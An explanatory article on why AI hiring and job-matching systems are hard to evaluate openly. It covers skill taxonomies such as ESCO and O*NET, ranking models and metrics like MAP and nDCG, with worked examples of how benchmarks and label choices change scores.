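# Why AI hiring and talent-matching systems are hard to evaluate openly

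## What do hiring and talent-matching systems do, and how are they scored?

Hiring and talent-matching systems compare descriptions of jobs with descriptions of people to rank candidates for a job or vacancies for a jobseeker. Researchers call this job-person matching, and use the term "candidate recommendation" for ranking candidates. Many systems also perform two smaller tasks, skill extraction and normalisation. Skill extraction identifies the required skills in a text. Normalisation maps free wording, such as an unusual job title, to its standard entry in a taxonomy, which is an organised list of occupations or skills with fixed identifiers. Two widely used taxonomies are the European Commission's ESCO and the US Department of Labor's O*NET.

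Job platforms run these systems at the largest scale. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes job search at LinkedIn, where the ranking stage must be able to score 3.15 million items per second. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), Bied, Caillou and colleagues list other systems at Indeed and CareerBuilder, and several they tested at the French public employment service, the state agency that helps unemployed people find work. Half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* (2024). Some are only starting to use it. The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* describes a Greek matching tool, still in development, whose first version covers only tourism and hospitality.

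Adoption among employers is patchier. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 27% reported AI in recruiting. That includes tasks like interview scheduling, so the share whose software ranks candidates is probably lower. Of those asked how they judge whether their AI investments succeed, 56% said they do not formally measure it.

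### One advertisement, step by step

An invented job advertisement reads, "Data Analyst (Leeds, hybrid). You will build dashboards in Tableau and query our databases in SQL. We offer 28 days' leave."

Skill extraction comes first. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) shows one way to do it, in a project that turns a large collection of US job advertisements into public statistics. A classifier first separates the sentences that mention skills from those that do not, so the line about leave would drop out. A larger model then searches ESCO for the skills closest in meaning to each remaining sentence. The filter removes false positives and avoids running the larger model on every sentence. *Natural Language Processing for Human Resources* (Otani, Bhutani and Hruschka, 2024), a survey of the field, describes another common method, which labels the words of a sentence one after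 another to mark where a skill phrase begins and ends.

Both methods have difficulty with what an advertisement leaves unsaid. The website of WorkRB, a public benchmark for this kind of software, gives an example in which a system should infer the skill of data visualisation from the phrase "built dashboards in Tableau". Otani and colleagues give a harder example, in which an advertisement for a truck driver may never mention a driving licence.

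Normalisation follows, or happens in the same step if the extractor searches a taxonomy directly. The system must strip the location and working pattern from the title "Data Analyst (Leeds, hybrid)" and match the rest to the entry for data analysts. It must also match "Dashboards in Tableau" to one of the 13,939 skills in ESCO's version 1.2.0. The system does the same to each résumé, so a candidate's "visual reporting" and an employer's "dashboards" can be assigned the same identifier, although the phrases share no words.

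The system then ranks the matches. Bied and colleagues point out that all recommenders, however much they differ inside, compute a score for each pairing of person and vacancy, sort by that score, and show the top of the list. A simple score counts how many of the required skills appear in the résumé. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a richer one, a weighted sum of skill fit, experience, location, salary, closeness of meaning and company preference, with weights that the user can change. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public competition for matching systems, describes comparing extracted and normalised items as a valid and widely used method. It adds that large language models can now take account of details this method tends to lose, such as seniority or evidence that a candidate has actually used a skill.

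An early mistake affects every later stage. If the extractor misses data visualisation in a résumé, the candidate's score drops and she moves down the list. A single vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, so the recruiter may stop reading before reaching her. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* report that employers mostly used automated tools at the start of hiring, before applicants had any direct contact with a person. *Recruitment rewired* (ICO, 2026) concludes that many of these employers are likely relying on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, and the ICO studied their processes rather than applicants' outcomes, so it can describe how a good candidate might be overlooked but not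 how often that happens. The candidate would also be unlikely to find out why, since most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to explain how the employer processed her information.

Errors affect jobseekers who receive recommendations differently. A jobseeker may never see a suitable vacancy, or may spend an evening on an unsuitable one. Bied and colleagues' mathematical model of job search accounts for the effort of applying and the psychological toll of a rejection.

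### The models that do the ranking

The oldest method still in wide use is word matching, usually with a formula called BM25. It scores a document by the query words that appear in it. A rare word like "Tableau" counts for more than a common one like "team", each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and an adjustment for length stops long résumés from ranking higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is fast and easy to inspect, but it gives no credit for synonyms. *JobMatchAI* gives the example of a résumé that lists Kubernetes, which gets no credit when the advertisement asks for "container orchestration", even though Kubernetes is a program for managing software containers.

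Embedding models address that problem by turning each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then compares two vectors, typically by the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system can compute the vectors of a million résumés in advance, so a new advertisement needs only one run of the model and a million quick comparisons. Some embedding models are general-purpose, while others, like the JobBERT family, are specialised for labour-market text. One of the French systems applies the same idea to whole records, representing each jobseeker and each vacancy by 872 numbers computed from location, skills and other features.

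Several teams in TalentCLEF 2026 still used word matching, running BM25 alongside embedding models. Gasco and colleagues suggest that exact matching may help because the field has so many standard skill names.

An embedding model compresses each résumé without reference to the job it will be compared with. A reranker, usually of a type called a cross-encoder, instead takes the advertisement and one résumé together as a single input and scores the pair, so it can compare a particular requirement with a particular line of experience. This is slower, because the system has to run the model again for every pair. Most large systems therefore use embeddings to gather a broad pool and a reranker to order the top results. *Synapse* (2026) adopts this design for matching résumés with vacancies, and nine of the 12 teams whose candidate-ranking systems Gasco and colleagues describe used a reranker of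 some kind. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's reranker handles the top 250 results, so it cannot move up anyone the first stage ranked lower than that.

Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, are now used at almost every stage. LinkedIn's reranker is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which engineers trained to imitate larger ones. In TalentCLEF 2026, the winning team in candidate ranking added extracted skills and tasks to advertisements and résumés before comparing them. Other teams had an LLM score candidates one at a time, rank several at once, or compare them in successive rounds of a tournament. *Synapse* notes that LLM evaluation takes too much computing to run across a large collection, which is why it too comes after retrieval.

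Some evaluations also use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades answers in place of a human. Developers want an outside standard because a system's own match score cannot serve as one. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) explains that the score can rank candidates within one embedding model but is not evidence that the ranking is good, and that different models produce scores on different scales. A match scored 0.82 by one model may be worse than a match scored 0.74 by another. The paper therefore uses GPT-4.1 to grade each pair of advertisement and candidate separately, without telling it which model retrieved the pair.

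### Precision, recall, MAP and nDCG

A conventional test needs queries, targets and gold labels. Queries are the items given to the system (here, advertisements). Targets are the skills or candidates it must rank in response, and gold labels are the answers that human annotators marked as correct.

Precision is the share of the returned targets that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct targets that the system returned. A recruiter with time for ten résumés will care mostly about precision, while a well-qualified applicant has more reason to care about recall. Both measures depend on how many results are counted, so researchers state a cut-off. Recall@10, for example, is recall within the first ten results. Bied and colleagues take the people who found work in a given week and compute the share whose new job was among the system's top k vacancies, with k usually 10, 20, 50 or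 100.

Return to the data analyst, and suppose that annotators marked two skills as correct, SQL and data visualisation. A system returns this list:

| Rank | Skill | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SQL | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | accounting | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | web design | no | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | data visualisation | yes | 2/4 | 2/2 |

Average precision condenses the list into one number. Take the precision at each rank where a correct skill appears, add these up, and divide by the number of gold labels:

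(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

If the two correct skills had been at ranks 1 and 2, the score would have been 1, and at ranks 3 and 4 it would have been (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or about 0.42. A correct skill that the system never returns adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor, so a third gold label missing from the list would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5. Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of these scores over all the queries in a test. In candidate ranking at TalentCLEF 2026, the winning team reached a MAP of 0.714 across English and Spanish, compared with 0.383 for the organisers' baseline system.

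MAP uses binary relevance: a target is right or wrong. Often that is too crude, since an analyst who cannot write SQL is in more trouble than one who has never used a particular charting tool. Graded relevance puts each target on a scale. In TalentCLEF's skill-ranking task, a core skill, which the job needs at any employer, has grade 2, and a contextual skill, which depends on the workplace, has grade 1. The usual score for graded labels is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Its basic form starts with a sum over the ranks i of the list:

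DCG = sum of grade(i) / log2(i + 1)

The logarithm reduces the weight of answers lower in the ranking. An answer at rank 1 keeps its full grade because log2(2) = 1, while an answer at rank 4 has its grade divided by log2(5), about 2.32. Dividing the DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose data visualisation is the core skill in the example and SQL a contextual one. The system ranked SQL first and data visualisation fourth, so its DCG is 1/1 + 2/2.32 = 1.86. The ideal order would have scored 2/1 + 1/1.58 = 2.63, so the nDCG is 0.71. If SQL were the core skill instead, the same list would have an nDCG of 0.92, but its average precision would still be 0.75.

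### What an outsider needs

An evaluation is open when someone unconnected with the system can repeat it and get the same result. To do that, they need the data, the task definition, the scoring code and access to the system.

The data consists of the queries, the targets and the gold labels. The task definition specifies what goes in, what should come out and what counts as correct, and includes the instructions that annotators followed. The scoring code is needed because the textbook formulas have variants. A common variant of nDCG replaces each grade with 2^grade − 1, to reward the best answers more heavily. On the list above, with data visualisation as the core skill, this lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.63, although the system and the labels are the same. Outsiders need access so that they can run the system, or at least obtain its output on inputs they choose. Without it, they can only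 take the developer's figures on trust.

Borisyuk and colleagues at LinkedIn describe the architecture and training of their ranker in detail, but outsiders cannot reproduce their evaluation. They changed how they converted relevance grades into training labels, which raised nDCG over the first ten job results from 0.7583 to 0.8420. The grades, from 0 to 4, come from an in-house LLM judge that applies the company's own relevance policy. The judge's agreement with human labels is a respectable 0.77, on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because nobody outside LinkedIn can use the judge to rerun the comparison, the gain shows LinkedIn's progress only by its own standard and cannot be compared with anyone else's nDCG. According to WorkRB's website, developers evaluate these systems "mostly behind closed doors".

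TalentCLEF comes much closer, with public test collections and an online scoring platform that stays available after the competition. But its results cover only the systems that teams chose to enter.

*WorkRB* (De Lange, Deniz and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, describes a fragmented field with three main obstacles to open evaluation. Studies label jobs and skills with different taxonomies, so a correct answer in one may have no exact equivalent in another. They also define their tasks differently, so two scores for "skill extraction" may measure different abilities. Finally, strict privacy laws cover sensitive personal data such as career histories and pay records, so the people who hold the most realistic test data can seldom share it.

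## Why do ESCO, O*NET and other taxonomies make results hard to compare?

Most tests of skill extraction and normalisation take their gold labels from a taxonomy. The taxonomy determines which answers a system can give, how many wrong answers it must avoid, and how finely it must distinguish one job from another. Researchers who use different taxonomies are therefore in effect testing systems on different tasks, even if they all report mean average precision (MAP).

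### How ESCO and O*NET are built

The European Commission began work on ESCO in 2010. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data, each EU member state had its own classification of occupations and skills, which made it harder to match people with work across borders. ESCO's occupations extend ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification of jobs. ISCO supplies the top four levels of the hierarchy, according to a UK government evaluation on alphagov, the government's public code-sharing site. ESCO's own occupations start at level five, and each belongs to exactly one ISCO code.

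ESCO organizes skills in a hierarchy separate from its occupations. The hierarchy covers knowledge as well as abilities, and its entries can be as specific as "use CADD software" (computer-aided design and drafting). Every entry has a preferred name, alternative names and a description, in up to 28 languages. ESCO links each occupation to relevant skills and marks each skill as essential or optional for that occupation.

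O*NET puts more effort into measurement. It lists 1,016 occupational titles and has detailed data, in English, on 923 of them. It rates occupations on the same 35 broad skills, such as reading comprehension and negotiation, scoring each skill's importance from 1 to 5 and its level from 0 to 7. For farm equipment mechanics, the sample rows in O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) give negotiation an importance of 2.00 and a level of 1.50, each the average of eight analysts' ratings.

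O*NET's finer detail is in other files. One links occupations to named software, such as Adobe Acrobat. Another holds more than 20,000 task statements, which are short descriptions of things people do at work. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* explains that in O*NET's model each task belongs to a single occupation, so similar work in two occupations has two identifiers.

ESCO and O*NET are also updated on different schedules. The latest version of ESCO, 1.2.1, came out in December 2025. O*NET has had four releases from that month on, most recently 31.0 in August 2026. But each O*NET release updates only part of the database. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that 31.0 added new data from job holders and occupational experts for 208 occupations.

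Many countries also have their own taxonomies. France's public employment service maintains one called ROME. Singapore's SkillsFuture framework organises skills by sector and grades many of them by proficiency. The UK has just officially launched a national list of skills, which has 607 groups at its third level and will be updated annually, according to Wonkhe's *The UK Standard Skills Classification gets an update*.

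### One sentence, two answers

*Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* prints a barista's job advertisement beside the O*NET and ESCO entries that the project's software found in it. The software returns one list for the whole advertisement, but it is easy to see which results go with which lines:

| Line in the advertisement | O*NET task | ESCO skill |
|---|---|---|
| "Serve quality beverages in a timely and engaging manner" | Prepare or serve hot or cold beverages | preparing food and drinks |
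| "Organize products on our shelves and restock as necessary" | Restock storage areas, replenishing items on shelves | decide on products to be stocked |

For the second line, most readers would accept the O*NET task but question the ESCO skill, since deciding what to stock is usually a manager's job. A scoring program cannot make that comparison, because the two entries have unrelated identifiers. They also describe different things, since the task is a piece of work that belongs to a particular occupation, while the skill is an ability that someone might use in many occupations. If the gold label is the O*NET task, the program will mark every possible ESCO answer wrong.

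Scoring each output against gold labels from its own taxonomy doesn't make the scores comparable either, because the lists differ so much in length. Suppose each query has one correct answer and the measure is recall@10. A system that ranked skills at random would score 10/35, or about 29%, on O*NET's 35 broad skills, and 10/13,939, or 0.07%, on ESCO's 13,939 skills. A recall@10 of 40% is therefore a little better than chance on O*NET and more than 500 times better than chance on ESCO.

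The project used both taxonomies because O*NET describes tasks in detail but has too few skills, with too little text about each, to train a skill extractor. The researchers kept O*NET as the framework and used ESCO's skills.

### What a crosswalk loses

The usual way to connect two taxonomies is a crosswalk. Some of its links are exact matches, where two entries cover the same work. Others are close matches, where the entries overlap but differ slightly, or links from an entry to a broader or narrower one.

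ESCO has about three occupations for every one in O*NET, which means many links between them cannot be one-to-one. R-bloggers' *The boring part first* (2026) describes a crosswalk between 3,349 ISCO or ESCO entries and 958 O*NET occupations. The crosswalk links managers of sports, recreation and cultural centres to two O*NET occupations, and O*NET's single entry for legislators to more than one ISCO or ESCO entry.

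Converting a test through links like these changes the scores. Suppose an annotator labelled an advertisement with an O*NET occupation, and the crosswalk links that occupation to three in ESCO. The advertised job is really only one of the three, but the converted test counts them all as correct. A system ranks the right one first and the other two 10th and 20th. Its average precision is:

(1/1 + 2/10 + 3/20) / 3 = 0.45

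Against a label made directly in ESCO, the same list would have scored 1.

Economists face a similar problem when they apply O*NET's ratings to European data. *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016), from the Polish research institute IBS, passes the ratings through a series of classifications and averages them at every step. If a skill has an importance of 5 in one occupation and 1 in another, merging the two gives a 3, which describes neither. The UK government's evaluation of O*NET, also on alphagov, found that some occupations have no match in the UK's classification and that the ratings for others rely heavily on averaging.

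The European Commission and the US Department of Labor took more care with the official crosswalk between ESCO and O*NET, which they built between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The Commission's data scientists fine-tuned a language model to compare names and descriptions, and used it to suggest ten ESCO occupations for each O*NET occupation. A member of the ESCO team then decided how each pair was related, and a second checked the decision. If they disagreed, a third stepped in. The Department of Labor reviewed the results, and the two teams discussed any remaining differences.

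They worked in three batches, so that human decisions on one batch could guide the choice of model for later ones. The best model put 85% of the exact matches at the top of its list. That figure may be slightly too high, since the validators started from a model's suggestions and were less likely to notice a match that no model had proposed.

The finished crosswalk links every ESCO occupation to at least one O*NET occupation, but many of those links are broad, narrow or close rather than exact. The Commission publishes a second version with looser "related" matches, which it warns are of lower quality because neither its own quality checks nor the American review covered them. Both versions map only occupations, so neither can convert a list of O*NET tasks into a list of ESCO skills.

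### How MELO turns crosswalks into tests

A crosswalk is also a large set of human judgements about which job titles mean the same thing. *MELO* (Retyk, Gascó and colleagues, 2024) reuses those judgements as gold labels. Its 48 datasets, in 21 languages, are built from the official crosswalks that link O*NET and European countries' taxonomies to ESCO. Each query is the name of an occupation in a national taxonomy, and the system must find the matching occupation in ESCO.

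Most source taxonomies produce two datasets, one with ESCO's names in the same language as the queries and one with them in English. O*NET's queries are already in English, so its second dataset has ESCO names in eight languages. The number of queries ranges from 96 for Norway to 4,438 for Bulgaria.

MELO kept a query only if it had a single exact match in ESCO or, failing that, a single narrow match. This excluded entries with several exact matches and entries too vague to assign to one ESCO occupation. The filter is sensible because ambiguous queries make poor test questions, but it left only 633 of O*NET's 1,016 occupations, which shows how imperfectly the two main taxonomies correspond. MELO therefore tests systems on the occupations that map most clearly to ESCO, and its scores probably overstate how well the same systems would handle a whole national taxonomy.

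The main measure is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A query scores 1 if the first correct answer is at rank 1, 1/2 if it is at rank 2, 1/3 if it is at rank 3, and so on, and the MRR is the mean over all queries. It suits this task because ESCO has many names for each occupation, and finding any one of them is enough. Retyk and colleagues tested word-matching methods and embedding models, none of which they had trained for the task. These are some of the results:

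| Source taxonomy | BM25 | BM25 on dictionary forms | OpenAI embeddings | OpenAI embeddings, English targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (O*NET) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.68 | – |
| Germany | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Spain | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Netherlands | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Denmark | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

In the first row, reducing words to their dictionary forms, so that "managers" becomes "manager", doubles BM25's score on O*NET, adding 0.31. This is probably because O*NET's titles are plural and ESCO's are singular. Then replacing the corrected word matching with the best embedding model adds only another 0.08. In the Netherlands and Denmark, reducing words to their dictionary forms makes almost no difference.

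Every kind of system scores higher when job titles are worded like ESCO's. Many official Danish titles are spelled almost like ESCO's Danish names, which makes them easy to match. Across the same-language datasets, the correlation between a system's score and how much the titles differed from ESCO's was −0.80 for a method that counts spelling differences and still −0.62 for OpenAI's model. The model's higher score on Danish (0.62) than on Spanish (0.54) therefore does not show that it understands Danish better.

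The ranking of the systems is much more stable than their scores. OpenAI's model and another called E5 ranked in the top two on all ten datasets for the countries in the table. Someone choosing between embedding models could therefore learn a lot from any one of these datasets, as long as all the models were tested on it. But all ten use ESCO as the target, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold for systems matching text to O*NET tasks.

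### One taxonomy, several versions

Even studies that all use ESCO may use different lists, because ESCO is updated over time. The European Commission issues major updates, which add content, and minor ones, which correct existing content. Version 1.1, a major update from January 2022, added 68 occupations, 354 skills and 158 knowledge entries, according to DZS, a Czech agency for international education. The next major update, version 1.2, came in May 2024.

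Test sets keep the ESCO version that was current when they were built. Three skill extraction sets in the WorkRB benchmark use version 1.1.0 and have 13,891 possible answers, while its task of recommending skills for an occupation has 13,939 (De Lange and colleagues). *Enhancing Job Matching* (Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2025) uses version 1.1.1 and counts 13,896. The MELO benchmark mixes versions because each country mapped its taxonomy to the ESCO version current at the time: 1.0.3 for Germany, 1.0.8 for Spain and 1.1.1 for Sweden. The Commission's published list goes straight from version 1 to 1.1, so anyone trying to reconstruct the German or Spanish test will not find the version they need there.

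Going from 13,891 skills to 13,939 should hardly move a score, because it adds only about a third of one per cent more wrong answers to choose from. Changes to the links and names matter more, because some tests take their gold labels from them. The European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1* describes an update that added and removed no entries but revised the links of occupations that had too many skills. A test of matching occupations to skills would now have different correct answers for those occupations. The update also removed alternative names that merely repeated the preferred one. In a normalisation test that uses alternative names as queries, any such repeats would have been trivial to match.

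O*NET can change more between releases than its version numbers suggest. In February 2026 it went from five Job Zones, which grade occupations by how much preparation they need, to four, so a system that predicts "Job Zone 4" may be right under one release and wrong under the next. In May, version 30.3 reorganised the whole database into three parts and renamed many files. It also dropped the files on tools used and work values, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, so researchers who need them must go back to version 30.2.

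Researchers can at least remove the obstacle of differing versions with little effort, by stating which version they use and keeping to it. The European Commission publishes files that list every change between one ESCO release and the next, and WorkRB lets users load a chosen version by name.

### Misleading names, missing skills and uneven detail

Even when everyone uses the same version of a taxonomy, a skill's name can be misleading. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026), a report on a skill extraction competition, points to the ESCO skill "guide staff". The name sounds like ordinary people management, but the description is about keeping a team informed of the rules on grants, so the skill belongs to grant administration. Similarly, the description of "apply conflict management" concerns someone with a gambling problem.

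The competition's LLM judge used the skills' descriptions as well as their names. It compared "guide staff" with 1,873 sentences from advertisements and other queries, and never graded it above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. For one of those sentences, a question about whether applicants could motivate and direct their employees, "supervise staff" received one of the top two grades. That skill has no restriction hidden in its description. An annotator who saw only the names would probably have grouped the two skills together.

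The judge followed ESCO's definition, but a recruiter who sees "guide staff" on a screen will go by the name alone. It is debatable which reading is right, and the fault is arguably ESCO's. This makes results hard to compare because two teams can both report matching text to ESCO when one used the names and the other used the descriptions.

Saroglou and colleagues tested one general-purpose embedding model with different parts of each ESCO entry and measured how often its first answer was correct. For skills, accuracy was 22% with preferred names alone and 12% with descriptions alone. For occupations, adding descriptions to names raised accuracy from 24% to 33%. Because the choice of text can nearly halve a score, results are hard to compare when papers don't report which parts they used.

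ESCO also lacks some skills. It did not contain prompt engineering, cloud-native deployment or the monitoring of machine-learning systems when they first appeared in job advertisements, according to *SkiLLens* (De Santo, Malandri and colleagues, 2026). The team searched 18 million advertisements from 28 European countries for terms that resembled ESCO skills but were not in the list. GPT-4 removed the obvious mistakes, and labour-market experts from each country reviewed the rest, accepting 3,552 of 4,941 proposed skills (72%).

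The total of 3,552 includes new ways of describing existing skills as well as new skills, and it adds up the results of separate national reviews, so it is not a count of the skills missing from ESCO. Still, the experts confirmed prompt engineering as new, and a test that accepts only ESCO entries as answers cannot give a system credit for finding it. The final stage of SkiLLens has the same limitation because it gives a language model the three nearest ESCO skills and tells it to choose one even if it is unsure.

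Test sets often leave out skills that the taxonomy lacks. The skill test set that Saroglou and colleagues use has 981 labels marked "unknown" in place of an ESCO skill, and the team removed these before scoring how well its models linked sentences to skills. This is reasonable for testing matching to ESCO, but it does little to test how a system would treat an applicant whose main skill is newer than the taxonomy. ESCO can also take a long time to add new skills. Its newest ones date from May 2024, since version 1.2.1 added no content.

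The level of detail also varies from skill to skill. *Automated Skill Decomposition Meets Expert Ontologies* (Le and Abel, 2025) tested whether language models could break a broad skill down into narrower ones. The correct answers came from a hierarchy of 14,580 entries that combined ESCO with ROME. The 2,857 entries with at least one narrower skill beneath them had a median of 2, a mean of 7.29 and a maximum of 270. The test used only the 288 broad skills with between 5 and 12 narrower ones, a range Le and Abel considered practical.

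Uneven detail in a taxonomy can distort scores for ordinary skill extraction in the same way. If the taxonomy divides a skill into dozens of variants, a system can interpret a job advertisement correctly and still choose a variant close to the gold label, which scores zero under binary relevance. The system is more likely to match the gold label when there are only two variants. It may therefore score lower in an industry just because the taxonomy's editors covered that industry in more detail.

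### Would a single standard solve the problem?

ESCO was an attempt to solve this problem within Europe by having everyone adopt one taxonomy. Sixteen years after work on it began, the member states still have their own lists, which is why MELO had so many crosswalks to draw on.

Countries have good reasons to keep their own taxonomies. The UK government's evaluation praises O*NET as well established and reliable, but notes that it was not designed for the UK, where technology, regulation and the mix of industries differ. For example, England divides its lawyers into solicitors and barristers and the US does not, so an English law firm needs a distinction that would confuse an American one.

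Taxonomies also serve different purposes. O*NET's occupations follow the classification used for US government employment statistics. Statisticians need stable categories to compare one decade with the next, while employers want prompt engineering added now. Economists use O*NET's ratings to estimate which occupations are open to automation or remote work, which they could not do with ESCO, which links skills to occupations as essential or optional. Using a taxonomy from elsewhere makes more sense where no detailed local one is available. For instance, Saroglou and colleagues tested their system on 542 Ethiopian vacancies that trained staff had labelled with ESCO occupations.

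A more modest proposal is for each country to keep its taxonomy and for researchers to agree on one for testing. Every system would then have the same identifiers and the same number of possible wrong answers. But if researchers chose ESCO, for example, a tool built around O*NET would have to pass its answers through a crosswalk first, and the test would partly measure the crosswalk.

Using the same taxonomy and crosswalks is not enough to make results comparable. Before MELO, the ESCO team ran a very similar test. It matched job titles from O*NET and from the Latvian, Spanish, Swedish and Italian taxonomies to ESCO, and checked the answers against the official crosswalks. MELO covers all five of those sources. But the ESCO team accepted any type of match as correct, while Retyk and colleagues accepted only exact and narrow ones and removed the ambiguous queries. Retyk and colleagues therefore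 concluded that the two sets of results were not comparable.

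## Why do studies of the same task measure different things?

Two studies can use the same version of ESCO but differ on what counts as a skill or who counts as a good match for a job.

### What counts as a skill?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a skill, as Green, Maynard and Lin found in *Development of a Benchmark Corpus to Support Entity Recognition in Job Descriptions* (2022). Some let LinkedIn users define skills for themselves, some counted anything in the "Skills" section of a profile, and others looked up terms in a public list such as O*NET.

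Green and colleagues discuss the phrase "monitoring budgets, developing forecasts, and investigating variances". One earlier system picked out only "budgets" and "forecasts" as skills. Green and colleagues define skills to include tasks that people can perform, so they count three skills in the phrase, each with its verb.

Researchers also differ in what they ask a system to return. Some ask only whether a sentence mentions a skill. Others want the exact words, the matching taxonomy entry, or a ranking of every skill in the taxonomy. Studies that mark words usually report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

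F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It equals 1 only if both are perfect, and it is low if either is low.

Suppose a system identifies the budgets and forecasts in the example but misses the variances. The table shows how it would score under six definitions of the task. The gold labels for the two definitions that use a taxonomy are invented.

| Task | Correct answer | System's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
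| Say whether the phrase mentions a skill | yes | yes | accuracy 1 |
| Mark skills as nouns | budgets; forecasts | budgets; forecasts | F1 1 |
| Mark skills as whole phrases, exact matches only | monitoring budgets; developing forecasts; investigating variances | budgets; forecasts | F1 0 |
| Mark skills as whole phrases, with credit for each word | the same six words | budgets; forecasts | F1 0.50 |
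| Link to one taxonomy entry | budgeting | forecasting | accuracy 0 |
| Rank a whole taxonomy | budgeting; forecasting; variance analysis | forecasting 1st, budgeting 2nd, variance analysis 40th | average precision 0.69 |

With credit for each word, precision is 1 because both marked words are correct, but recall is 1/3 because there were six words to find. The zero for linking is harsh, since forecasting is in the phrase. Musazade, Mezei and Zhang (2026) point out in *UniSkill* that such tests have problems when they assume that each mention has only one correct entry.

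The best definition depends on the purpose. A tool that compares résumés with advertisements needs taxonomy entries, but marking words in the text works better for finding skills that no taxonomy lists. Green and colleagues give the example of "onboarding new hires", which neither ESCO nor O*NET contained in 2022.

### A 2022 benchmark and its successors

Green and colleagues built a public corpus to give researchers a common definition. Twenty-five crowd workers marked about 18,600 entities in 10,000 sentences from UK job advertisements, using five types: skills, qualifications, experience, occupations and domains. The researchers had planned to separate hard skills from soft ones, but 40% of the annotators in early trials called "familiarity with European Standards" a soft skill, so they merged the two. Their baseline model, a statistical method that labels words in sequence, reached an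 F1 of 0.59.

Even the quality of the labels depends on how one measures it. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement between two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Green and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 over all words and 0.73 over the words that annotators had marked. Measured as F1 between pairs of annotators, agreement on the marked words was 0.90.

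Many later datasets require ESCO entries as answers instead of marked words, and language models now write much of the training data. According to Musazade and colleagues, one dataset from 2023 has sentences written by GPT-3.5 for 99.5% of ESCO's skills. Other datasets use a different input or question. In UniSkill, the task is to decide whether a university course matches an ESCO skill, and the best model has an F1 of 0.87. One of the 12 tasks in *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, is to mark the skills, job titles and cities in recruiters' search queries. The best language model has an F1 of 0.92 on that task.

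The scores of 0.59, 0.87 and 0.92 come from tasks of different difficulty, so they don't show steady progress. A search query is much easier to mark than a sentence from an advertisement because it is short and consists mostly of the things to be marked. UniSkill's yes-or-no question is easier too. In its test set, 130 of the 301 pairs of course sentence and skill are matches, so a program that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.60, slightly higher than Green and colleagues' trained model got on its own task.

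### What counts as a good match?

Researchers studying job-person matching often take their gold labels from events on a job platform or in a company's hiring process, and each kind of event leaves something out.

| Signal used as truth | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Someone opened a vacancy or profile | Whether the person could do the job |
| Application | The jobseeker wanted the job enough to apply | The employer's view |
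| Recruiter's judgement | One reader thought the résumé good enough | The jobseeker's wishes, and what another recruiter would have said |
| Interview | The employer wanted to meet the person, or was satisfied afterwards | How anyone rejected on paper would have done |
| Hire | Both sides agreed | The runners-up who could also have done the job, and how the new employee performed |

Recruiters who screen candidates for employers have to predict who would accept an offer as well as judge who fits the job, as *Delegation in Hiring* (Cowgill and Perkowski, 2024) explains. A recruiter might therefore pass over an excellent candidate who seems likely to decline, and the data would show a bad match.

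All these signals also lack outcomes for candidates whom nobody saw. If a recruiter looks at only the first 20 results, the platform has evidence about only those 20 people. When a new system recommends someone whom the old system ranked 300th, no click or interview shows whether the recommendation was right. If researchers count such people as failures, a new system scores better the more closely it imitates the old one.

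*PJB* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding Chinese résumés that suit a job description, defines a match as enough evidence of competence and experience to qualify for the job, whether or not an interview or offer would follow. Two language models judged the matches, and people spot-checked about 20% of the queries. This definition makes the labels less dependent on employers' habits, but a system scores well by agreeing with a language model's reading of a résumé.

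EHR-Bench includes both kinds of label in one task. Yang and colleagues gave 12 language models a résumé and a job description and asked whether the two matched. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad matches recognised, so guessing gets 50%. On 486 pairs labelled by recruitment experts, the models scored between 84% and 95%. On 900 pairs with labels from a recruitment platform's records, they scored between 52% and 57%.

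The two sets contain different pairs, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But the way the platform's pairs were labelled makes the labels hard to predict. Human resources staff had marked 478 of the 900 pairs as satisfactory. In another 215, the jobseeker had applied but the staff had not marked the pair as satisfactory. In the remaining 207, the jobseeker had looked at the vacancy but never applied. Some of these last jobseekers may have been qualified, but they are all labelled as not fitting the job.

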